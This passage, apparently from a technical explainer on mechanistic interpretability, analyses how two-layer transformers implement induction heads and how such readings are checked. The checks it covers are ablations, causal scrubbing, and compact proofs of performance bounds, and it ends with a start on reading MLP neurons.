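The first head doesn't have to be perfect either. Suppose it puts 0.6 of its attention on the previous position, 0.2 on the current one and 0.2 on the one two back. The second head's weight on B then falls to 0.67, because traces of A also appear in the previous-token blocks at positions 1, 3 and 4. Doubling the match score to 10 raises the weight to 0.94.

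If A has occurred more than once before, the head averages over the tokens that followed it. In "start A B C A D A", B and D each get 0.49 of the attention. The formal task in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) instead asks for the token after the most recent earlier occurrence, which here is D. To solve that version, the head would also need a position term that favours later matches.

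### Why the text needs a start token

Position 0 has no predecessor, so the first head can attend only to position 0 itself and records the first token as its own predecessor. This is harmless with a start token, because that token never appears again. Without one, in the text "A B C A", the first A has A in both blocks. The final A then matches both the first A and B, and gives each a weight of 0.497. The model would be as likely to repeat A as to continue with B.

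The start token also gives the head somewhere to attend when there is no match. In the example so far, a token that hasn't occurred before gives every source a score of 0, so the head copies an average of the whole text. Elhage and colleagues observed that induction heads without a match attend to the start token and do nothing. We can build in this behaviour by giving the start token a score of 3 from every destination and setting its column in the OV table to zero. At C in "start A B C", the head then puts 0.87 of its attention on the start token.

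But the resting place also takes attention away from real matches. At the final A of the original text, it lowers the weight on B from 0.974 to 0.865. Increasing the match score to 8 raises that weight to 0.99.

### Recognising the mechanism in a trained model

In a trained model, the tokens don't have separate blocks of dimensions, and a rotation of the stream would mix such blocks anyway. The products that run from tokens to tokens or logits remain readable. In the hand-built model, before the addition of the resting score, they are:

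| Product | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| W_U W_OV1 W_E | First head's direct effect on the logits | 0 |
| W_E^T W_QK2 W_E | Second head's QK table without composition | 0 |
| W_E^T W_QK2 W_OV1 W_E | Second head's scores through the first head's keys | 5 Id |
| W_U W_OV2 W_E | Second head's effect on the logits | 5 Id |

Someone who read each head in isolation, as in a one-layer model, would conclude that the first head does nothing and that the second copies tokens from no place in particular. The mechanism appears only in the third product. This suggests the following procedure for a trained model:

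1. Find a previous-token head in the first layer. Its position scores should be highest at a distance of one, by a margin that differences between tokens rarely overturn.
2. For each second-layer head, compute the key-side table W_E^T W_QK2 W_OV1 W_E, in factored form. Composition scores can narrow down which heads to try.
3. Test whether this table matches equal tokens. Each diagonal entry should be among the largest in its row, and the eigenvalues should be mostly positive.
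4. Test whether the second head's OV table copies, using its diagonal and eigenvalues in the same way.

The first step matters because the other tests don't show which position the first head reads. If the first head attended to the current position instead of the previous one, the key-side table could be the same. But the second head would attend to earlier copies of A rather than to the tokens after them, and would predict A.

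In the third step, as with any QK table, we should subtract each row's mean before computing eigenvalues, which we can do by subtracting the mean embedding from the W_E on the right. This doesn't remove a constant added to a column, because such a constant makes every destination attend more to whatever follows a certain token. If these column constants are large, the head may fail to match a token to its earlier occurrence even though the token's diagonal entry is positive. We can detect this by comparing each diagonal entry with the rest of its row.

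The non-zero eigenvalues of the key-side table are those of a 64 by 64 matrix:

W_V1 W_E W_E^T W_Q2^T W_K2 W_O1

A real induction head may do poorly on a strict copying test. Catruna and Radoi examined the OV table of one induction head in a diffusion model. Only about one source token in five raised its own logit more than any other token's when the head attended to it. That is far more often than chance, so the head clearly copies, but it would fail a test that required this result for most tokens.

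### The induction heads of 2021

Elhage and colleagues applied the two eigenvalue tests to every head of their two-layer model. They plotted each head as a point, with one axis showing how positive the eigenvalues of its key-side table were and the other showing the same for its OV table. All the induction heads fell in the extreme corner where both sets of eigenvalues are positive.

They raised the objection that this might be circular, since they had first noticed these heads because of their high K-composition and were now examining the K-composition term again. They answered that a large term need not be positive. The selection did not require the key-side eigenvalues to be positive or the OV circuits to copy.

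The error in their composition score makes the objection somewhat stronger. The faulty score was higher for heads whose queries read the same directions as the previous-token head's values, which is half of what matching requires. But it still couldn't distinguish positive eigenvalues from negative ones, because replacing W_QK2 with its negative would flip the sign of every matching eigenvalue and leave the score unchanged. The error doesn't affect the OV test.

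The two tests show that a pair of heads has the right parts, but they don't compare the matching term with the other terms in the second head's attention score. If another term is larger, the head will attend elsewhere. We can check by computing every term for a particular text, in the units of the attention score, as Catruna and Radoi did.

### Shifting positions instead of tokens

Another way to build an induction head moves position vectors rather than tokens. The Transformer Circuits Thread calls it "pointer arithmetic" and includes it among its exercises. It works in three steps:

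1. The first-layer head attends to an earlier copy of the present token. The present token matches itself just as well, so the head also needs a term that lowers the score of its own position.
2. The head copies the position vector of that earlier copy into spare dimensions of the stream at the present position.
3. The second-layer head rotates the copied vector forward by one position when it forms its query, and compares the result with the position vectors of the sources.

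In "start A B C A", the first head attends from position 4 to position 1 and brings back the vector for position 1. The second head turns this into the vector for position 2 and attends to B. The first head now does the matching and the second does the shifting, which reverses their earlier roles. The second head receives the first head's output through its queries, so this is Q-composition.

The method requires position vectors in the stream, so it cannot work in the 2021 models or in models with rotary encoding. GPT-2 has such vectors, and Olsson and colleagues report evidence that it uses the method. Shifting tokens works under all these position schemes, because a previous-token head needs position only to determine where it attends.

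The key-side test would miss a head of this kind. One should instead look for a first-layer head whose own QK table matches equal tokens, and then compute

W_P^T W_OV1^T W_QK2 W_P

where W_P holds the position vectors. The rows of this table are the positions that the first head copied from, and its columns are the positions that the second head can attend to. The largest entries should lie just above the diagonal, where the column is one position after the row.

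The two methods also differ when the current token has occurred several times before. With token shifting, each source has its own key, and each match gets the full score. With position shifting, the first head outputs an average of several position vectors. If A occurred at two distant positions, each vector is halved in the average, which roughly halves the score for each continuation. Position shifting therefore needs larger weights to handle frequent tokens.

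### Why one layer is not enough

Olsson and colleagues give a short argument that a single attention layer can't contain an induction head. The head must attend to a token because of the token before it, but a first-layer attention score depends only on the source, the destination and their positions. Compare these two texts:

- "start A B C D A", where B should come next
- "start C B A D A", where D should come next

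B, D and the final A are at the same positions in both texts. A first-layer head attending from the final A therefore gives B the same score in both texts. D's score is also the same in both, so the ratio between their attention weights can't change.

The argument is convincing for one head, but several heads together can handle particular texts that one head can't. One head could put nearly all its attention on an A at position 1, if there is one, and add nothing to the logits. Otherwise it would attend to D and raise D's logit. A second head could do the same with an A at position 3 and the token B. Together they solve both texts. But each head checks for A at only one position, so a longer text would need many more heads. A general limit therefore has to depend on the model's size.

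Sanford and colleagues proved such a limit. Suppose a one-layer transformer has h heads, an embedding dimension of m and p bits of precision. If it solves the induction task on every sequence of length n over an alphabet of three symbols, then

h · m · p = Ω(n)

which means that the product must be at least some fixed fraction of n. The conditions on the model are very loose. Queries, keys and values may be any functions of the position and the embedding, not only linear ones. The output may be any function of the position and the final vector, so adding an MLP after the attention layer doesn't help. Precision of p bits means that one can round the outputs of these functions and of the heads to p bits without changing any answer.

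The proof turns the model into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has a number i between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing i, and he must then name her ith bit. She needs to send at least k bits, because with fewer, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them for some i.

Alice and Bob now build a sequence for the transformer. Her bits take every second place. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and the sequence ends with a question mark. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is

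0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The final question mark has occurred once before, followed by 0, so a model that solves the induction task outputs the bit Bob wants.

Each head produces a weighted average over all positions, which splits into a part from Alice's positions and a part from Bob's. Bob can therefore compute this output without Alice's bits if, for each head, she sends him the average of the values at her positions and the logarithm of their total attention weight before normalisation. That takes at most C·h·m·p bits for some constant C. The message must have at least k bits, and n = 2k + 1, so hmp is at least (n − 1)/(2C).

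Two layers avoid this because the first layer can combine each of Alice's bits with the symbol of Bob's that precedes it, after which their contributions no longer separate. Sanford and colleagues note that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions and about log n bits of precision if the alphabet has at most n symbols, so they call the one-layer requirement exponentially larger. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformers by hand, cites the result to explain why its own induction heads need more than one layer.

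The theorem concerns how hmp must grow with context length, and it doesn't rule out a one-layer solution at the size of the 2021 models. With 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, hmp is 147,456, far more than their context of 2,048 tokens. In practice, such models don't seem to find a solution. The one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained never formed induction heads, and the scores of those that Catruna and Radoi trained stayed near zero on a test of copying from repeated random tokens.

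### Letting one layer see the previous token

If one-layer models fail because their keys contain nothing about the previous token, a small change to the keys should help. Olsson and colleagues tested this with "smeared keys". Each head has a trainable number α, and its key at position j becomes

σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

where σ is the logistic function, which turns α into a number between 0 and 1. The first position keeps its own key. If σ(α) is close to 0, each source has its predecessor's key, and an ordinary QK table that matches equal tokens is enough for induction.

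The change had the predicted effect. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Ordinary one-layer models never improved much on this measure, but those with smeared keys did. Smeared keys also made models with two or more layers improve earlier in training.

Smeared keys are cruder than a previous-token head because they add the two tokens' keys together instead of storing them in separate dimensions. In "start A B C A" with a match score of 5 and σ(α) = 0.5, the final A gives B, the first A and itself a score of 2.5 each, so each gets 0.32 of the attention. B gets more attention than the other two only if σ(α) moves towards 0, and then the head can no longer use the source's own token in its keys.

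### Matching more than one token

A head that matches only one token has little information about what comes next after a common word such as "the", which may have had dozens of different continuations. To find B in an earlier "X A B" when the text ends in "X A", a head has to make two comparisons. The present token must equal the one just before the source (B), and the token before the present one must equal the one two places before the source. The second comparison needs two first-layer heads, one that looks back one position for the query and one that looks back two for the key. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of their two-layer models did this, because those models contained heads that attended a little further back than the previous token.

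D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out what such a circuit computes. Their construction has a first-layer head for each of the last k positions, and each head stores its token in a separate block, as in the worked example. One second-layer head then compares the last k tokens of the text with the k tokens before each source. Every agreement at place r adds β_r to the score, so the score of source s is

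S(s) = Σ_r β_r · [the contexts agree at place r]

where r = 1 is the most recent token. The attention-weighted average of the source tokens serves directly as the prediction:

P(m) = ( e^κ / V + Σ_{s: token m} e^{S(s)} ) / ( e^κ + Σ_s e^{S(s)} )

The sums run over sources with a full context before them, V is the vocabulary size, and κ is the start token's score.

If the β_r are very large, only complete matches count, and the formula gives the share of times each token followed this exact context. With moderate values, partial matches count too. Suppose β₁ = 3 and β₂ = 2. A complete match has a weight of e⁵ ≈ 148, and a match on the most recent token alone has a weight of e³ ≈ 20. If B followed "X A" once and C followed A five times in other contexts, B gets 60% of the weight from these matches and C gets 40%. Doubling both β values raises B's share to 92%.

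Partial matching is useful because long contexts rarely recur. Before neural networks, language models dealt with this by blending the statistics of long and short contexts, which is called smoothing. The start token smooths in another way, by acting like a fixed number of imaginary observations spread evenly over the vocabulary. With a single-token context, a match score of 5 and a start score of 3, those imaginary observations together count as e^(3−5) = 0.14 of a real one.

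D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer models on artificial sequences over five tokens, in which each token depended on the previous two. The rule changed from one sequence to the next, so the models had to infer it from the sequence itself. One model was a standard transformer with a 64-dimensional stream, LayerNorm and an MLP. It learned first-layer heads that copied the previous token and the one before it, and a second-layer head that matched both.

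The second layer's attention depended on the data. When the rules for different contexts were unrelated and a start token was available, it attended to complete matches and the start token. When contexts that shared their most recent token had similar rules, it also attended to partial matches. In that case, the hand-built version, which had only β₁ and β₂ left to learn, did as well as the fully trained models. Training made β₁ larger than β₂, so agreement on the most recent token received more weight.

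A moderate match score in a trained head may therefore be the best way to use limited evidence rather than a sign of incomplete learning.

### Induction when the present token is hidden

The usual induction head can't work in Catruna and Radoi's diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens. Its query comes from the embedding of the current token, but every hidden position has the same mask embedding, so the query has to come from the neighbouring tokens instead.

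The first layer of these models has a previous-token head and a next-token head. Both write at the hidden position and at every possible source. A second-layer head then looks for a source with the same neighbour and copies the token there. For a first-layer head that appears on both sides, the relevant table is

W_E^T W_OV1^T W_QK2 W_OV1 W_E

which combines Q- and K-composition. A search of the key-side table alone would miss the match, because the mask's embedding gives the same row for every hidden position.

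Catruna and Radoi took six such models, with two or three layers and no LayerNorm, and split their attention scores into terms. In the selected induction heads, the term with a first-layer head on both sides contributed 2.7 to 8.3 to the score of the correct source, while every other term contributed less than 2.4. These heads gave the correct source 0.25 to 0.70 of their attention, and the next-best head gave it about 0.03.

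They also varied how many neighbours of the hidden token matched the source. They measured how much the repetition raised the correct token's log-probability:

| Matching neighbours on each side | Gain in nats |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| One | 2.28 |
| Two | 4.29 |

The second neighbour matters a great deal, although the first-layer heads that attend two positions away are weaker than those that attend to adjacent positions. Catruna and Radoi attribute the second neighbour's effect to sharper attention. A second match raises the correct source's score, and the softmax turns a modest difference in scores into a large difference in weights. Neighbours beyond the second added almost nothing.

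Seeing both sides doesn't make each side's mechanism stronger. With only the left neighbours visible, a two-layer diffusion model gained 2.23 nats, while an ordinary model of the same design gained 3.46. With both sides visible, the diffusion model gained 4.39, close to the sum of its gains from each side alone. It also copied from later text about as well as from earlier text.

### How training produces the two heads

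Induction heads appear suddenly during training. In the models of Olsson and colleagues, they formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, at the same time as a visible bump in the loss. The form of the key-side table suggests one reason. The matching term contains the product W_QK2 W_OV1, so improving one head's factor helps little while the other head's factor is still close to random.

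Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) reproduced the sudden change in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, using random vectors as tokens instead of language. The last vector in each sequence is correlated with one earlier vector, and the model must output the vector that follows the earlier one. There are no fixed pairs to memorise. The transformers' loss stayed flat, dropped sharply and levelled off again. During the drop, measures of previous-token attention and induction attention rose together to nearly their maximum, and the previous-token head always formed in an earlier layer. The learned attention layers also worked on images of handwritten characters once Gonon and colleagues had trained new input and output layers.

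To study the matching weights alone, they fixed a perfect previous-token head and the copying weights, and trained only the second head's query-key matrix. Fixing the first head this way is equivalent to shifting every key by one position, the extreme case of smeared keys. They proved that if gradient descent brings the loss to zero and some technical assumptions about late training hold, the matrix keeps growing while its direction settles. For a matrix of a given size, this final direction gives the largest margin between the correct source's score and the other scores. Attention therefore concentrates more and more on the match.

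The smallest margin grows very slowly. It is about ½ log τ after τ steps, so each additional unit takes roughly e² = 7.4 times as many steps. The proof covers exact matches and squared error. Language models train with a different loss, so the rate may not carry over to them. In some experiments, the matrix's cosine similarity to the predicted direction was only 0.8 to 0.95 when training ended. The theory also does not explain the sudden drop in loss, because it starts from a model that already has a previous-token head.

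## Checking a reading against the running model

The path expansion is exact, but a reading of it omits most of its terms. Someone who describes a two-layer model as a previous-token head feeding a few induction heads keeps a handful of the hundreds of terms, sums up each in a sentence, and assumes that the rest hardly matter. We can't confirm that assumption from the weights alone, because a term's importance depends on which texts the model is run on and how the term competes with others in the softmax. A reading is therefore a hypothesis about what the model does when it runs, and some tests of that hypothesis are much harder to pass than others.

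### Repeated random tokens

The easiest test for an induction head uses repeated random tokens. Elhage and colleagues drew tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, repeated the sequence three times after a start token, and looked at where each head attended. In ordinary text, a simple copying head can look like an induction head because the next token is often plausible anyway. In random text, no continuation is more plausible than another, so only the repetition makes the next token predictable.

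The suspected induction heads passed the test, since from the second copy onwards they attended to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. When drawing the patterns, Elhage and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the source token's value vector. This hides the attention that heads give to the start token when they have no match, because that token's value vector is small.

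Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that shows this behaviour and also raises the attended token's logit. To test the attention part, they choose 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeat the sequence four times and average the head's attention to the matching positions. To test copying, they convert the head's output into logits, subtract the mean and discard the negative values. They then measure how much of the remaining increase goes to the attended token rather than to the other tokens in the sample.

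In small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with measures taken from the weights. The copying score correlated with the eigenvalue score of the OV circuit. The attention score correlated with the trace of the key-side matching table. Olsson and colleagues summed this table over all earlier heads, weighting each head by how much it attends to the previous token.

A head that fails on random repeats can't be following the general rule, however strongly its tables show matching and copying. But passing doesn't show which mechanism a head uses, because heads that shift position vectors and heads that shift tokens both pass. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a forum post, warns that people often cite the mechanism and the behaviour as a single definition, although the evidence for each is different.

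Random repeats also hide some differences between heads. Nearly every earlier copy of a token has the same successor, so the prediction is the same whichever copy the head attends to most. In ordinary text the successors often differ, and *Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025) found that the induction heads of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B then weight them in diverse ways that depend on the context.

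### Limiting the depth of the paths

Random repeats don't show whether it is safe to ignore the 144 virtual heads on ordinary text. Each could be negligible while all of them together matter. We can't simply switch them off, because the model never computes their outputs separately. Elhage and colleagues found a way to remove them all at once by running the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save all attention patterns.
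2. Run it with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream instead. Every head now reads only the embedding, and the logits come from the direct path alone. Record the loss.
3. Run it with the saved patterns again. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run instead. The logits now contain the direct path and the single-head terms. Record the loss.
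4. Repeat step 3. The logits now also include paths through two heads. In a two-layer model there are no longer paths, so the loss should equal the original loss.

For example, suppose a two-layer model has one number in its stream and one head per layer. The stream starts at 1, the first head adds 2 times what it reads, and the second adds 3 times what it reads. The full model outputs (1 + 2)(1 + 3) = 12, of which 1 comes from the direct path, 2 + 3 = 5 from the two heads acting separately, and 6 from the second head reading the first head's output.

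| Run | First head computes / adds | Second head computes / adds | Final stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 / 2 | 9 / 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 / 2 | 9 / 9 | 12 |

In the third run, the second head computes 9 because it reads the first head's output, but it adds only the 3 saved earlier. The path through both heads is therefore missing from the result.

The drop in loss between the last two runs measures what all virtual heads contribute together. Elhage and colleagues found it to be fairly small in their two-layer model, which was consistent with their decision to ignore the virtual heads. A large drop would have counted against that decision. They then split the single-head terms by layer, and the results gave them reason to concentrate on the second layer.

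The first layer may still be indispensable. The saved attention patterns come from the intact model, so a second-layer head keeps the pattern that the previous-token head helped produce, even in runs that remove the path through both heads. The experiment then counts the benefit towards the second layer. Elhage and colleagues stress that the experiment rules out only V-composition as important and does not test composition through queries and keys, though they think variants of the algorithm could isolate those.

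Olsson and colleagues faced the same choice when they removed single heads from their small models. A "pattern-preserving" ablation deletes a head's output but keeps all attention patterns as they were. A previous-token head can look almost useless in this test because it mainly affects a later head's pattern. A full ablation lets the later patterns change, so it would reveal that effect.

### Replacing a head with its rule

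Removing a head shows that it matters, but not that our description of it is right. For that, we can replace the head's attention with what the description predicts. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, reported such a test in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His team had trained two-layer attention-only models, which reliably formed previous-token heads and induction heads, often one of each. They replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and compared the loss with the loss after ablating the head:

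share recovered = (L_ablated − L_idealised) / (L_ablated − L_original)

If ablating a head raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.10, for instance, and the idealised head gives 3.035, the rule recovers 65%. The results were as follows:

| Head | Idealised attention | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Always the previous token | 99% |
| Induction head | The start token and exact matches of one token | About 65% |
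| Induction head | The same, plus matches of two tokens in a row | About 75% |

The label "previous-token head" therefore describes nearly everything useful that the first head does. The simple induction rule describes most, but clearly not all, of what the second head contributes.

The missing quarter is the share of the head's benefit that depends on attending in ways the rule doesn't describe, not the share of tokens on which the rule fails. The copying weights stayed in place, so the gap concerns only where the head attends. The head may match three or more tokens, accept similar tokens as matches, or prefer some earlier occurrences to others. It may also do something unrelated to induction. Some of the gap could come from the idealised scores, if they divide attention between the matches and the start token less well than the trained head does. A single percentage can't distinguish these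 explanations, but each suggests a further rule to try, as the 10 points gained from two-token matches show.

### Causal scrubbing

Scherlis's replacement tests where a head attends, but not how the model computes where to attend. Causal scrubbing tests both. It starts with a hypothesis about which paths through the model carry information that matters, then gives all the remaining paths input from a different, randomly chosen text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should hardly change.

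In 2022, researchers applied this method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The model handled positions the same way as the 2021 models and had one clear previous-token head and two induction heads. They measured the loss only after tokens for which induction generally improves on bigram statistics. They chose these tokens in advance, without checking whether induction would help in any particular example.

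The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on these positions. When the induction heads received a different text altogether, the loss rose to 0.213. The hypothesis has to explain this difference of 0.053. A hypothesis that leaves the loss at 0.194 recovers about 35% of it.

They began with the textbook account. The induction head's queries and values come straight from the token embeddings, and its keys come only from the previous-token head, which always copies the token before. They tested this for each of the three inputs alone and then for all of them together, and revised the hypothesis five times:

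| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All first-layer heads contribute, through their average attention to the present and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Queries and keys may use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Four first-layer heads keep their real attention patterns | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
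| 4. Three of those heads act as if they attended only to their own position | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. The previous-token head has some exceptions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first revision raised the total by 27 points, more than any other. It follows from the fact, missing from the textbook account, that many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token. Each of these heads adds a fixed transformation of that token's embedding to the residual stream, and the second layer learns to read the sum rather than the embedding alone.

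Someone reading the weights can allow for this. If a_h is the average attention that first-layer head h pays to its own position, the stream holds approximately

E' = (Id + Σ_h a_h W_OV^h) W_E

for the present token, leaving normalisation aside. Using E' in place of W_E on the query side of the matching table, and in the second head's OV table, should bring both closer to what the model computes. The averages a_h have to come from running the model, though.

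The third revision deals with heads whose average attention is misleading. Three first-layer heads often attended to every copy of the current token, so the last "Democratic" in a text attended to all the earlier ones. In the first layer, this has the same effect as a token attending to itself, because identical tokens have identical embeddings, though the attention patterns look very different. The researchers first let these heads and the previous-token head run normally, which recovered 91%. They then replaced the three heads' attention with pure self-attention and took the remainder from another text. This recovered only 86%, but it is a better explanation in one respect, because it specifies what the heads do.

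The last revision describes where the previous-token head does not follow its rule. For instance, the tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe in "I've" into two tokens, and the head at "ve" skipped both and attended to "I". The head also behaved unusually after "a" and "an", and at full stops and the word "to". Adding a crude list of such cases raised the total to 89%.

These results illustrate a weakness of the method, since a hypothesis that everything matters would recover 100% and explain nothing. A high percentage is therefore stronger evidence when the test scrambles more of the model. Because the percentage compares average losses, it can also exceed 100 or fall below zero, and gains on some texts can hide errors on others.

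The table also shows how errors accumulate. In each row, the last figure is within two points of the product of the other three. For the textbook account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36, against a measured 0.35. If this pattern holds generally, a reading with three parts that each recover 90% would recover only about 73% as a whole. Testing the parts of a circuit one at a time therefore overstates how much the whole reading recovers.

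The 35% and Scherlis's 65% are compatible because his idealised head received the correct matches directly, while the scrubbed head had to find them using only the inputs the hypothesis allowed. The rule can be a fairly good description of what the head does even if the textbook account of its inputs is too simple. The low figure didn't surprise the researchers, and the people who wrote the induction heads paper had guessed it roughly right when asked.

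### Proving a bound from the weights

All the tests so far use samples of text, and the model might behave differently on other text. A proof can cover every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* shows how a reading of the weights can make such a proof short enough to be practical.

Its one-layer models have a 32-dimensional stream and a vocabulary of the integers from 0 to 63. Each input is a sequence of four integers, and the model must output the largest. The researchers trained 151 models from different random starting points, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

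In these models, the QK table is almost exactly rank one, with a largest singular value about 620 times the next. Whatever the last token is, the attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the source integer rises by 1, so each integer gets about 3.4 times the attention of the one below it. The OV table copies, with diagonal entries that are on average 21.7 higher than the other entries. The diagonal entry is the largest in its row for all but the seven or so smallest integers. The direct path and the position terms are small.

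The hardest inputs are near ties. With one 31 and three 30s, the model puts 0.53 of its attention on the 31 and 0.47 on the 30s together. Copying then favours 31 by only about 0.07 × 21.7 = 1.5. Entries in the direct path are typically about 2.5 in size, so they could reverse that preference.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program, given the weights of any such model, returns a number no higher than the model's true accuracy. The second is a record of running that program on a particular model. The record is much longer than the argument, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

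The brute-force program runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. Its bound is exact, but the number of operations grows as the vocabulary size to the power k + 1, where k is the input length.

A much shorter proof uses the separation into a direct path, a QK circuit and an OV circuit. Because the softmax is convex and the paths' outputs are added together, the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different integers. For example, checking inputs such as 7, 7, 40, 20 and 12, 12, 40, 20 shows that the model is right on 7, 12, 40, 20. The computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is still 125 trillion combinations, so the researchers also looked for proofs that avoid looping over triples of tokens.

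Those proofs need the actual contents of the tables. For instance, if attention barely depends on the last token, the program can treat that dependence as a small error and assume its worst possible value. The researchers call this a pessimal ablation. Other ablations replace the unexplained part of a model with zeros or with values from another text, but a proof must use whatever values reduce the model's performance most.

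Averaging shows how understanding tightens such a bound. Suppose we want a lower bound on f(x, y) + g(y, z) without trying every triple (x, y, z). Let f be 10 if y is 0 and 0 if y is 1. Let g be 0 if y is 0 and 10 if y is 1, plus or minus 1 depending on z. The true minimum of the sum is 9. Minimising f and g separately gives a bound of 0 − 1 = −1, because each minimum uses a different y. But if we know that g hardly depends on z, we can move its average over z into f. The new f is 10 everywhere, and what remains of g is at least −1, so the bound becomes 10 − 1 = 9.

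The proofs gave the following results, averaged over the 151 models. "Unexplained dimensions" is how many numbers one would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are right.

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 2^30 | 99.9% |
| Three separate paths (cubic) | 2^25 | 2^14 | 95.3% |
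| No loops over triples (sub-cubic) | 2^21 | 2^13 | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 2^13 | 34.9% |
| Low-rank QK table | 2^22 | 2^12 | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the remainder | 2^22 | 2^12 | 28.4% |
| Low-rank QK table and direct path | 2^21 | 2^13 | 61.0% |

Splitting the model into its paths makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the bound by less than five points. Shortening the proof further lowers the bound much more. The researchers couldn't shorten the part about the OV table much, and they think this is partly because they don't understand how the table's low-rank factors produce copying.

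The program returns a valid lower bound for any weights, so a mistaken reading can make the bound loose but can't make the theorem false. The 70.2% is such a bound, not an estimate of the model's accuracy, and its distance from 99.9% reflects what the proof leaves out and its worst-case assumptions. Among proofs that treat the QK table as rank one, the bounds were tighter for models whose tables were closer to rank one, even though the proofs were equally long. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

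### Why noise loosens the bounds

The QK table is a product of several matrices, and each is also close to rank one. Replacing each matrix with a rank-one approximation would make the proof even shorter. But bounding the total error then requires assuming that the small errors combine in the worst possible way. This gives a limit orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the accuracy bound useless.

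If 1,024 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.32, but if they all have the same sign, they add up to 10.24. In the trained models, the errors mostly cancel, but a proof can't rely on this without justification, and the researchers suspect that often no short justification exists. Their only remedy was to multiply out the matrices, which the approximation was supposed to avoid. A deeper model would have more matrices and so more errors to combine.

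Later research has used such proofs to compare rival readings. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned two interpretations of networks that learn to combine permutations, its own and an earlier one, into proofs. The new interpretation gave higher bounds from shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this as a general way to grade mechanistic explanations, because a tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one.

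People wrote these proofs by hand for each kind of model, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to proofs about larger models. It explores building the proof from a sparse crosscoder, an auxiliary network trained to describe a model's activations with a few active features at a time. The OV circuit remains difficult in this approach too.

Other recent methods prove more limited statements. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search automatically for a circuit that provably agrees with the full model across a continuous region of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds a head's attention weights when its input varies within a small neighbourhood. Softmax preserves order, so a source is certain to keep the most attention if no other source's score can overtake its own. For a statement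 about several heads, the method finds the worst case for each head separately and adds the results. The total is a valid bound but can be pessimistic, because there may be no single input that is the worst for every head. Each guarantee also covers only the neighbourhood of one input, whereas the bounds for the largest-integer task cover all inputs.

The compact-proofs researchers suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that assume typical errors. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) develops such estimates for MLPs with random weights. To extend them to partly trained networks, it proposes treating the weights as a structured part, selected by training, plus a random part. The errors in the random part could then cancel, as random errors usually do, but the paper leaves the details to future work.

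## What the method still reads in larger models

The MLPs in an ordinary transformer hold about two thirds of its parameters. In a stream of width d, the four matrices of an attention layer have 4d² entries, while an MLP with the usual 4d neurons has 8d². Many heads also exchange information with the MLPs, so Elhage and colleagues expected that reading only the attention layers would explain less than a third of a large model. Within that part, they found that large models form many induction heads, which again depend on K-composition with a previous-token head.

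### Where the multiplication stops

An MLP multiplies the stream by an input matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the results by an output matrix W_out. Each number in the middle is a neuron. In a one-layer transformer, the MLP reads the embedding plus everything the heads have added, so the inputs to its neurons expand into the same paths as the logits did:

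a = (Id ⊗ W_in W_E) t + Σ_h (A^h ⊗ W_in W_OV^h W_E) t

The only change is that W_in replaces W_U. A neuron's row in W_in W_E lists how much each token excites or inhibits it as the current token, and its row in W_in W_OV^h W_E lists the same for tokens that head h attends to. If the current token contributes −1 and a head puts an attention weight of 0.8 on a token whose entry is 2.5, the neuron's input is −1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 1.

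On the output side, W_U W_out has one column per neuron, which lists how much a unit of that neuron's activity changes each logit. For the last MLP in any model, this is the neuron's entire effect, apart from the final normalisation.

We can't multiply the two sides together because of the nonlinear function between them. It is usually GeLU, which multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal random number is below x. The table shows what happens when a head adds 2 to a neuron's input:

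| Input from the other paths | Output without the head | Output with the head | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.841 | 2.996 | +2.155 |
| −1 | −0.159 | 0.841 | +1.000 |
| −3 | −0.004 | −0.159 | −0.155 |

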